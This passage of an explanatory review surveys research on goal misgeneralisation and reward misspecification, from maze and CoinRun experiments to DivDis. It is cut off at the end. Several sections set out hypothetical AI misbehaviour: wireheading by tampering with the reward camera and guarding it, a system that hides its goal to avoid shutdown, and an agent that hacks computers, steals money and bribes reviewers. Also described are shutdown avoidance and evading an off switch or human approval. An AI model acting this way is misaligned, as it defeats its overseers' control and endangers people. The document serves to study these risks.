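Koch and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to learn a proxy goal if it is simpler than the intended one, provides more frequent signals, or is easier to predict. "Move right" is a very simple rule, whereas going to the coin requires finding it in the picture. Keys probably became a proxy because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

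The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a possible reason for the effect of simplicity. Training searches for a combination of network parameters that earns a high reward. A simple goal may require particular values for only a few parameters and leave the rest free, so more combinations would produce it. With three parameters, the solutions for a goal that fixed one would form a surface, while those for a goal that fixed two would form a line, which a search is less likely to hit. This conjecture is untested, and one reader suspected in a reply that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

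The post suggests training a few hundred copies of a network to see which solutions come up. One such experiment covers a choice between goals that seem about equally simple.

### The same training with a different random seed

In another of their mazes, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, as if colour mattered more than shape. In a later version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then offered a yellow gem and a red line, and it again went to the yellow object.

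Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a fault in the later version. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. The agent may therefore have preferred the gem partly because the line was often invisible.

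They built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with pure colours and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000. In the first experiment, they used the same procedure to train 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Only the *random seed* differed, a number that here determined the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained on.

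Each agent then faced 1,000 test mazes with two objects. The researchers measured its preference for an object as the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference. They also checked that the agents were still competent. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

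Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several equally competent ones had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, their preferences varied much more, with many going for the line and others for the gem.

The explanation is how computers store colours. A picture has a red, a green and a blue channel, and pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking at only the red channel or only the green one, and either method works throughout training. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line on a black background is invisible. An agent that relies on this channel would choose the gem over a red line, but a green line over the gem. The same rule would make it seem to go by colour in the first test and by shape in the second.

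To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds and let them choose between a red and a green line, which should show the channel each agent relied on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels. Their preferences between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

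That is a lot for a single cause, but less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Another result doesn't fit the explanation. When 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, only one channel was useful, so they should all have generalised in the same way. Instead, they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

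They also looked for rare outcomes among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly competent. If the true rate is one in 512 runs, 100 runs have only about an 18% chance of producing such an agent, and reaching 95% would take around 1,500 runs. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single agent. The researchers also searched many measurements for anything unusual, and such a search will usually find something. Still, the same training procedure did produce competent agents with different goals.

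### Goals left over from earlier training

Many AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, studies how this affects agents in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The object is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent towards each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy towards each of the eight red or black objects. This made another 96 agents, for a total of 108 in their main analysis.

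In these training runs, the maze contained only the goal object, but in the tests it contained two objects at a time. The tests added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Training did not require the agents to be consistent in these choices. An agent could have chosen crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses. To measure consistency, Brown and Young used the Bradley-Terry formula to give every object a score for each agent. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.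 The result suggests that, out of distribution, these agents mostly behaved as if they had stable preferences.

Some features influenced those preferences more than others, and Brown and Young call this influence *salience*. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond favoured red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the earlier maze experiment had seemed to show. Brown and Young connect this emphasis on shape with the known tendency of such image-processing networks to classify by shape. A designer who assumed that agents always go by colour, or always by shape, would have been wrong in one of the two mazes.

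Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds highly, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first interfered with learning the second. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to favour red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal, so it had little pressure to learn the shape.

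### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young try to predict preferences like these without looking inside the agent or testing it. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. It then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting these numbers in the direction that most improves success at the training goal.

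The value of an object in this model is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $w$ is the list of ten numbers, and $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The table $S$ determines how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. If the object is the only one there, the simulated agent goes to it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

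If a stage of training runs to completion, the goal object's value ends up at a fixed target, $1/\tau$. The setting $\tau$ allows for the fact that real agents don't always reach their goal. The ten numbers change as follows, where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the goal's value before the stage:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi$$

Each stage thus adds just enough to bring the goal object up to the target, and the object's features share the increase. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and the features are equally salient and don't affect each other. The red diamond and the red cross then work out like this:

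| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, red is worth 0.50, so the red cross starts the second stage halfway to its target. The second stage adds the remaining 0.50, split between red and the cross. The diamond keeps its value, red gains, and the cross gets half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Brown and Young observed these effects. Reversing the order would swap the values of diamond and cross. If the goals had no feature in common, the order would make no difference, and Brown and Young found no strong effect of order in that case.

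Real features aren't equally salient, so Brown and Young estimate $S$ from the agents' behaviour. With their estimates, the cross gets about 67% of the increase in value when an agent trains on a red cross, but the diamond gets only about 44% when an agent trains on a red diamond. This explains why one agent favours crosses and the other favours red.

The method uses the same 57 estimated settings for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure drops to 79.03% for only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects, which is the better measure of a preference between them. These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to estimate the settings, but the average error was only about 1% higher on training histories they had held back, so overfitting is probably not a serious problem.

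On the stricter measure, a version that considered only the last training goal scored 71.69%, and one that included all the goals but ignored their order scored 78.58%. An agent's earlier goals help to predict its behaviour, but their order adds little on average. The method also worked on a new kind of training history. When its settings were estimated only from agents trained in one stage, its error on two-stage agents was about half that of assigning equal probability to every outcome.

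Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they can't measure how much the seed would have changed the results. Their method doesn't use the seed and still predicts most choices, which suggests that the seed wasn't the main influence in these mazes. All their agents also had the same kind of network, and none had more than two stages of training.

### Choice tests and retraining

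Researchers can detect a misgeneralised goal in a trained agent with a *choice test*, which separates features that always occurred together in training and records which one the agent follows. The tester doesn't need to understand how the network works. But the agent has to remain competent in the new situation, and the tester has to know how often the agent would reach each object by accident.

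The greater difficulty is thinking of the right features to test. Testing colour against shape seems natural to people, but many of the maze agents were following a single colour channel, which people don't perceive separately. Similarly, moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but only the test with a permeable wall showed that it wasn't pursuing the wall either.

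Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Brown and Young needed 27,600 episodes per agent to cover 276 pairs. If their objects also came in ten sizes, there would be 28,680 pairs. Scoring individual features reduces the work, but only for features that someone has listed.

A designer who has found the confusion can fix it with more varied training, as in CoinRun. Other researchers have tried to automate more of the process. Armstrong and colleagues used an agent that proposes two reward functions and asks a person which is meant, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses regret to choose training mazes.

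Retraining with many seeds can help a tester who doesn't know which features matter. If equally competent copies behave differently in some situation, the training data probably didn't determine what they should do there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came to examine the colour channels because their agents responded differently to the green line. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, since they may share the same inductive bias. In the original maze with the line and the gem, agents trained with several seeds all went for the yellow gem, which would have been the wrong object if the designer had wanted lines.

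The compute needed for retraining depends on the size of the system. Training 512 agents at 40 minutes each takes about 340 GPU hours, or two weeks on a single GPU. At the original 40 hours each, it would take more than two years. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier AI models. They warn that an explanation of such a model's behaviour may hold only for the copy that researchers examined, and not for one retrained with a different seed.

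## An agent that may want the reward signal or what it measures

Suppose a box displays how well the world is going, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and an agent receives the reading as its reward. The designers want the agent to make the world go well. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) use this thought experiment in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* to work out what a very capable agent would learn from such a signal.

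Although the box's feedback is never wrong, two goals fit everything the agent has experienced: "make the world go well" and "make the reading high". Both fit because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

The agent could test which of these goals is rewarded by holding a card with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6 at the time, the agent still receives a reward of 1, because the reward depends on what the camera sees. This feedback distinguishes the goals, but it rules out the one the designers intended. In CoinRun, by contrast, training on levels with the coin in a new place helped because the agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin.

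Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". Whatever people reward, the agent may infer that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute that inference. Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent acts on it and interferes with its own reward.

The problem can also arise without a magic box. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an AI system that people reward with a button for putting an apricot on a plate. They intend the system to get the reward only by providing a real apricot, but a sufficiently capable system could also get it by changing what the button does or taking over the channel that carries the signal.

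### Why the agent would try the card

Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. In plainer words, the assumptions are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where reward comes from.
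2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the reading.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test is cheap whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
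6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

A made-up example shows how the first four lead to the experiment. The box displays 0.6, and the agent assigns only a 1% probability to the hypothesis that reward follows the reading. It expects to act for another 1,000 steps, and the effort of holding up the card reduces its total reward by 0.1. If the hypothesis is true, the agent will learn to raise every later reward from 0.6 to 1, a total gain of 400. The expected gain is 1% of that, or 4, which is forty times the loss, so a rational agent would try the card.

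The agent would then know that its reward depends on the camera's reading. But a card can fall over, and people who notice the trick will remove the card. The agent can always make a high reading slightly more certain by guarding the camera better. The last two assumptions imply that it could win the resulting contest with people. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

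### Where the assumptions could fail

By the same arithmetic, an agent that looks only 10 steps ahead might never run the experiment, because the expected gain of 0.04 is less than what it would lose by running it. Cohen accepts that his argument may not apply to agents that are short-sighted in this way, or to agents that have stopped learning. He doubts that many developers will give up long-term planning or continual learning, because both are so useful.

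A strong enough bias would also prevent the test. If the agent gave the reading hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000, the expected gain from the test would be 0.004. Cohen thinks an agent that has only played chess probably has such a bias, because a world consisting of a chessboard is far simpler to specify than one containing the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. He expects agents that work in the wider economy to lack this protection, since they need a model of the physical world anyway.

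Cohen also thinks the penalty that developers use to keep a system close to a model of human behaviour could help somewhat. An agent under this penalty might leave the card alone even when it calculated that trying it was worthwhile. He expects the penalty to become much less useful once systems outperform people at most things, because imitating people would then hold them back.

Critics have mainly questioned whether the agent would try to get reward at all. They argue that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which needn't produce a system that seeks reward. A chess agent, for example, may simply try to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. It can't know at the start what counts as success, so to do well it has to treat reward as evidence, work out what produces it, and then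 do that. Cohen regards this as deliberately optimising reward, and he argues that an agent that found this strategy so effective in games would discover that it works elsewhere too.

The example gives good reason to think that a flexible agent will form a model of how reward arises, but it doesn't show what the agent will do with that model. A person can study a game's scoring system closely and still not want points gained by cheating.

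Watching the agent may also fail to show whether it wants the reward signal or what the signal measures. An agent that works hard to find out how its score is calculated may want a high score for its own sake, or it may want to do the task and need to know what counts as success.

Cohen personally estimates that humanity has at most a 61% chance of surviving the arrival of such agents. He assigns up to 48% to people preventing their deployment, 3% to nobody building them carelessly and 10% to the assumptions reliably failing. He calls these figures deliberately optimistic, and he adds them as if the routes to survival never overlapped. Someone who accepted the critics' view of reward would give the assumptions a chance of reliably failing much higher than 10%.

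### Five premises

Wireheading is only one way in which a wrong goal might lead to disaster. The general argument from reward multiplicity to catastrophe has five premises:

1. A harmful reward function fits the feedback as well as the intended one does.
2. Training produces a system that pursues the harmful one.
3. The system remains competent in new situations.
4. What the harmful function rewards most in those situations is disastrous for people.
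5. People find out too late to correct the system.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 33% chance. The results on people's choices make the first premise hard to deny as a matter of logic, and the game agents that ran skilfully past the coin show that an agent can stay competent while failing to pursue the intended goal. Most of the disagreement is about the other three premises.

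### Two assistants with the same record

Shah and colleagues imagine two systems that are an extreme case of the first premise. One does its task as intended, and the other hides a different goal so that nobody shuts it down. In the earlier examples, the proxy goal had to resemble the intended one closely enough to earn the same reward, but the hidden goal doesn't have to resemble it at all. A system that wanted to fill the solar system with chessboards would have the same reason to behave well in training as a system with almost any other long-term goal.

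Their more detailed story begins without deception. A company trains a system to write *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program's code). Programmers compare the proposals and click "merge" on the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. It also reads the internet and comes to understand how people monitor it. Then it finds a better method, which is to hack into other computers to run copies of itself, steal billions of dollars, and bribe people to click the button.

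The "merge" button plays the same role here as the camera. The two goals lead to different behaviour only after the system itself changes and can do things that it couldn't do when people were judging its work. A tester who moved objects around, as in the coin experiment, could miss this difference.

Shah and colleagues call this story quite implausible as written, though they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen. They expect inductive biases to make one goal much more likely than the other in most cases, but the fact that both goals fit the training data doesn't show which. Many of their examples were set up to go wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often misgeneralisation happens in practice.

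### If training picked a goal at random

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. To get a prediction, they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any function in this set.

The agent is now in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state, whose reward the agent receives only once. Carrying on leads to other states, some of which the agent can visit repeatedly. None of these states occurred in training, so any rewards for them are compatible with the agent's behaviour in training.

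Suppose a reward function gives 50 for the shutdown state and 3 for a room where the agent could stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying for ever is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards gives another function that fits the training equally well, but under it staying is worth 500 and shutting down is worth 3, so the agent stays.

The swap doesn't work in the other direction. With a reward of 5 for shutdown and 3 for the room, the agent compares 5 with 30 and carries on. After a swap, it compares 3 with 50 and still carries on. The agent chooses shutdown only if the reward for it is more than ten times the reward for the room.

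Each state that the agent could revisit often enough allows another such swap. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ times as many reward functions lead the agent to carry on as to shut down. With nine such states, the agent chooses shutdown under at most a tenth of the functions. The more weight the agent gives to the future, the more states qualify. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown, whatever its designers rewarded in training.

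The mathematics is simple, so the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Rewards can't be negative, which excludes agents that would prefer to stop because everything else is unpleasant. Shutdown gives a reward only once, however long the agent stays off. The new situation also has to be completely cut off from the old ones, because otherwise the rewards from training would limit what the agent could want there. Krakovna and Kramar present all these assumptions as simplifications, including the random draw, which matters most for the second premise.

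### What counting goals can show

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly disputed the argument that training will probably produce a system with a hidden goal because many more goals would lead a system to hide them than would make it do what its designers want. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply, falsely, that neural networks can't learn anything.

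Suppose a network has to answer 1,024 yes-or-no questions, and training supplies the right answers to 1,000. There are over 16 million ways to answer the other 24, all of which fit the training data, but only one gets every answer right. If training picked one of these at random, the network would get half of the new questions wrong on average. Real networks usually do far better, so training doesn't pick at random, and we can infer very little about the chance of getting a bad candidate from how many there are.

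Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers whose argument they criticised, replied that they had counted behaviours when they should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce each behaviour. If one rule takes ten fewer bits to write down than another, about a thousand times as many programs of a given length implement it, because the spare bits can take any value. This count favours simple rules and so predicts that networks will generalise well. It could still favour a hidden goal if such goals are simple or there are enough of them.

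Joe Carlsmith had already offered a looser argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He argued that if many kinds of goal would give a system a reason to scheme, and nobody knows what training favours, we should assign scheming a substantial probability until we find out. Belrose and Pope see the same mistake in this version, because it treats ignorance about the possibilities as grounds for giving each a roughly equal chance.

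Their criticism succeeds against any argument that infers a probability directly from the number of fitting reward functions, and the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's result is vulnerable to it. Hubinger's reply gives a better way of counting, but it leaves open which goals are simple for a neural network, and nobody can yet calculate that for a large system. The success of ordinary generalisation doesn't show that training will pick the intended goal either. "Run to the end of the level" was also a simple rule that worked on new levels of the usual kind, but it wasn't the intended goal.

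The second premise therefore depends on evidence about particular training methods. In the maze experiments, agents' preferences varied with their training history and with the features their networks learned most easily. Experiments on language models give some evidence about larger systems. None of this evidence supports a general claim that training tends to produce harmful goals.

### Treating a means as an end

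*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which a nearly right learned reward function produces the worst possible behaviour. This addresses another doubt about the fourth premise, which can seem implausible because one might expect a nearly right reward function to produce nearly right behaviour.

In one example, a person named Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice fits both explanations, but an assistant trying to help her would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

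Their mathematical example has three states, which a farm can illustrate. Waiting for the season gives a reward of 0, ploughing gives −1, and harvesting gives 20. The farmer waits 98 days on average, ploughs for one day, harvests the next, and then waits again. She earns $20 - 1 = 19$ over an average round of 100 days, or 0.19 a day. The worst plan is to plough the same field for ever, at −1 a day.

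Suppose an agent learns the right rewards for waiting and harvesting but gives ploughing +1, because people always seem keen to start ploughing. Under these learned rewards, following the farmer's plan would earn $21/100 = 0.21$ a day, while ploughing for ever would earn 1. The agent therefore ploughs for ever, which is the worst possible result for the farmer.

The mistake comes from confusing a state's reward with its *value*, which includes the rewards that the state leads to. Marklund and colleagues write a confused reward function as a mixture,

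$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best plan, and $\beta$ measures how far the two have been mixed up. On the farm, 7% is already enough to make endless ploughing the best plan. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if the harvest is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough.

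Comparisons between short clips can produce this confusion, because people may consider what is likely to happen after the clips end, while the usual training formula assumes that they consider only the reward inside each clip. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and people judge by value, the reward model learns the value function. It would give about 18.6 for ploughing and 19.8 for the harvest, with waiting at 0. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

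The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of the mixture probably won't hold in real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit but some step towards them that reduces reward is easy to repeat. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that small errors in reward are always harmless, but it doesn't show how common such environments are, or that the damage would be large by any standard outside the example.

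### How bad counts as catastrophic

The worst result on the farm is a daily loss of 1, which is too small to call a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look for a better standard for catastrophe than the best or the worst possible outcome. An agent can fall well short of the best outcome and still do good. A malicious agent would aim for the worst outcome, but the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a side effect of wanting something else.

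They use two other reference points. The *baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$, is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is what one gets by drawing the states of the world from the simplest possible probability distribution that is independent of people's preferences. An agent's performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

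$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

The number η runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent undoes of what people have built up or would go on to build.

In their worked example, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, with high rewards near one square and negative rewards near another. People have already moved the world close to the good square, and they keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path that ignores people's preferences is as likely to pass near the bad square as near the good one.

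An agent that scores 9 on this scale is beneficial, even if a perfect agent would score higher. One that scores 7.7 has caused about 1% of the damage of a full catastrophe, like a robot that knocks over a vase. An agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed half of what people had, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic, and one that scores 0 has destroyed all of it.

A drop of 7.8 on a grid is hard to interpret by itself, so Marklund and colleagues also consider the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. If a short program filled the cells without information about the player's preferences, the result would almost certainly contain no city. But it would be very unlikely to contain the buildings the player hates most, so it would be far better than what a malicious agent could do. This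 part of the argument is informal and assumes an ordinary programming language, since someone could invent one in which the perfect city has a very short description.

By this standard, an agent that used all of the world's energy to guard a camera would come close to η = 1. The CoinRun agent's failure was also goal misgeneralisation, but almost nothing of value depended on it.

The definition uses expected performance, which can hide a serious risk. An agent with a 90% chance of achieving 9 and a 10% chance of achieving 0 has an expected value of 8.1. That is above the baseline, so under this definition its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though it has a 10% chance of destroying everything. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such an agent would want to know the probability of the bad outcome as well as the average.

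### When correction comes too late

A wrong goal matters less if people can correct it in time. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a grid world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously, and the world was never reset. At first it chopped poorly, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required it to improve. Once it chopped well, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time.

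Where a few trees could still grow back, the agent eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers removed this minimum regrowth, the agent cut down every tree. The feedback that would have corrected its goal arrived only after the trees could no longer grow back.

Cohen is sceptical of two ways people might step in before that point with a more capable agent. The first is an off switch that the agent leaves out of its planning, so that it has no reason to resist. He argues that the agent could still start a second program to protect its reward, and that this program would keep running after someone switched off the agent. The second is having a person approve every action. He thinks this would add little protection, because an agent that wants to gain power must already choose actions that don't look suspicious.

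These arguments assume an agent that can outwit its overseers, and Cohen doesn't expect human-level systems to pose this danger, except by helping to build more advanced ones. Wrong goals may therefore become visible first in weaker systems. Shah and colleagues suggest another way to detect them. A system that deceives its designers must in some sense "know" that they wouldn't approve of its goal, and tools that examine a network's internal computations might find that knowledge. However, training a system to pass such an examination could produce one that evades the tools as well.

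## An agent that proposes two reward functions and asks which is meant

To solve the happy-videos problem, Armstrong proposes having the system produce both reward functions before it acts on either. Ordinary training returns only one reward function, but his method would return several, each simple and based on different features of the data. The system can then look for situations where the functions conflict, and a person can say which one they meant. The system is supposed to find these situations by itself, whereas in the coin experiment a researcher had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before moving it.

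### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when features that used to go together separate, so that it becomes unclear how to apply a concept built on them. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate this with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always came with it. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police robot with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for stopping their patients' hearts. We now usually define death as brain death, and would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

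*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is part of a goal, each way of extending it gives a different candidate reward function.

A great many candidate reward functions may fit the same feedback. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes training pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also sort the pictures correctly by the upper-left curve of one zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Additional unlabelled pictures help narrow down the candidates. If some of them show a zero above a one, the two digits no longer always match, but the curves within each digit still appear together, so the useful candidates are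 "top digit" and "bottom digit".

### Two classifiers from the same pictures

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give an algorithm of this kind for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. They call it DivDis. In their running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can get every one right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. The algorithm works as follows:

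1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more *heads*, which are output layers that each give their own answer.
2. Train every head to label the training pictures correctly.
3. During the same training, run the heads on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand, and penalise each pair of heads for giving related answers.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
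5. Keep the head that agrees with the person most often.

The penalty is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled pictures for which the first head outputs $a$ and the second outputs $b$. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, each of the four output pairs has a share of 1/4, and the penalty is 0. If both heads classify by the animal, each output determines the other, and the penalty is 1 bit.

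The mutual information penalty is 1 bit whether a head reverses the other's answer on every new picture or copies it, because the answer is equally predictable either way. Under a simpler penalty that rewarded the heads for disagreeing as often as possible, a head could reverse every answer while still using only the animal. Lee and colleagues also use an optional term that discourages a head from giving the same answer to every new picture.

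### What the heads found

In one test, Lee and colleagues used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. They removed all the mismatched pictures from the labelled data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. They did the same with photographs of celebrities, where an open mouth was the label and lipstick was the misleading feature, and with pairs of sentences, where negative words such as "never" always went with a contradiction.

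| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Celebrities | 50.0% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Sentences | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Ordinary training had neither the unlabelled pictures nor the 16 extra labels that DivDis used, so the comparison favours DivDis. In a fairer test, other methods also got labels from the new setting. DivDis with 4 of these labels did better than two such methods with 128.

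Most of the gain came from generating suitable candidates. Two networks trained separately on the bird pictures scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%. This supports the earlier caution about retraining with different seeds, because labels can only select among classifiers that have already been trained.

The method has trouble with features that are harder to learn. In one task, each picture combined four smaller images, and any of the four predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits reached 99.4% accuracy on digits alone. The best head for photographs of objects reached only 53.4%, barely above guessing, although Lee and colleagues give 68.7% as the upper bound. If the photograph had been the intended feature, the person would have had no good head to choose.

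The improvement was small on a more natural medical problem. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The classifier ranked a sick patient without a drain above a healthy patient 71.7% of the time with ordinary training and 73.7% of the time with DivDis. DivDis was worse than ordinary training on one of four pairs of features in the celebrity photographs. But it identified tumours with 90.4% accuracy on a large set of tissue images from a hospital that was absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

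### Unlabelled data without a distinguishing situation

Suppose every unlabelled picture also shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The animal classifier and the background classifier then always give the same answer, so no label could separate them. The penalty can't help either, because reducing it to zero would require one head to misclassify about half of these pictures. Training would therefore either leave the heads alike or make them disagree about pictures that aren't ambiguous.

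Lee and colleagues assume that the unlabelled data break the correlation, and they don't test what happens otherwise. But the formula shows that having some conflicting pictures may not be enough. The table gives the penalty for the pair of classifiers we want, assuming that cows and camels are equally common among the conflicting pictures.

| Share of pictures on which the right pair disagrees | Penalty for the right pair |
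|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 1.00 bit |

If 10% of the new pictures show an animal on the wrong background, the right pair receives a penalty of 0.53 bits, while a pair that disagrees on half of the pictures for an irrelevant reason receives none. Requiring correct labels on the training pictures makes such a pair less likely but may not rule it out.

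Experiments support this worry. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that these methods are highly sensitive to the mixture of unlabelled data, and that generating more candidates doesn't fix the problem in practice. Each method has its own best mixture. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), for instance, trains models to differ as much as possible on data from outside the training distribution, and its method works best when the intended and misleading features always conflict in that data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that needs no separate set of unlabelled examples, but the candidates still have to differ on something a person can judge.

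*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes the same limit for game agents, whose designers may need other assumptions if no level available before deployment is a distinguishing situation. The "merge" button would be such a case as long as the system couldn't hack other computers.

### One bit of feedback in CoinRun

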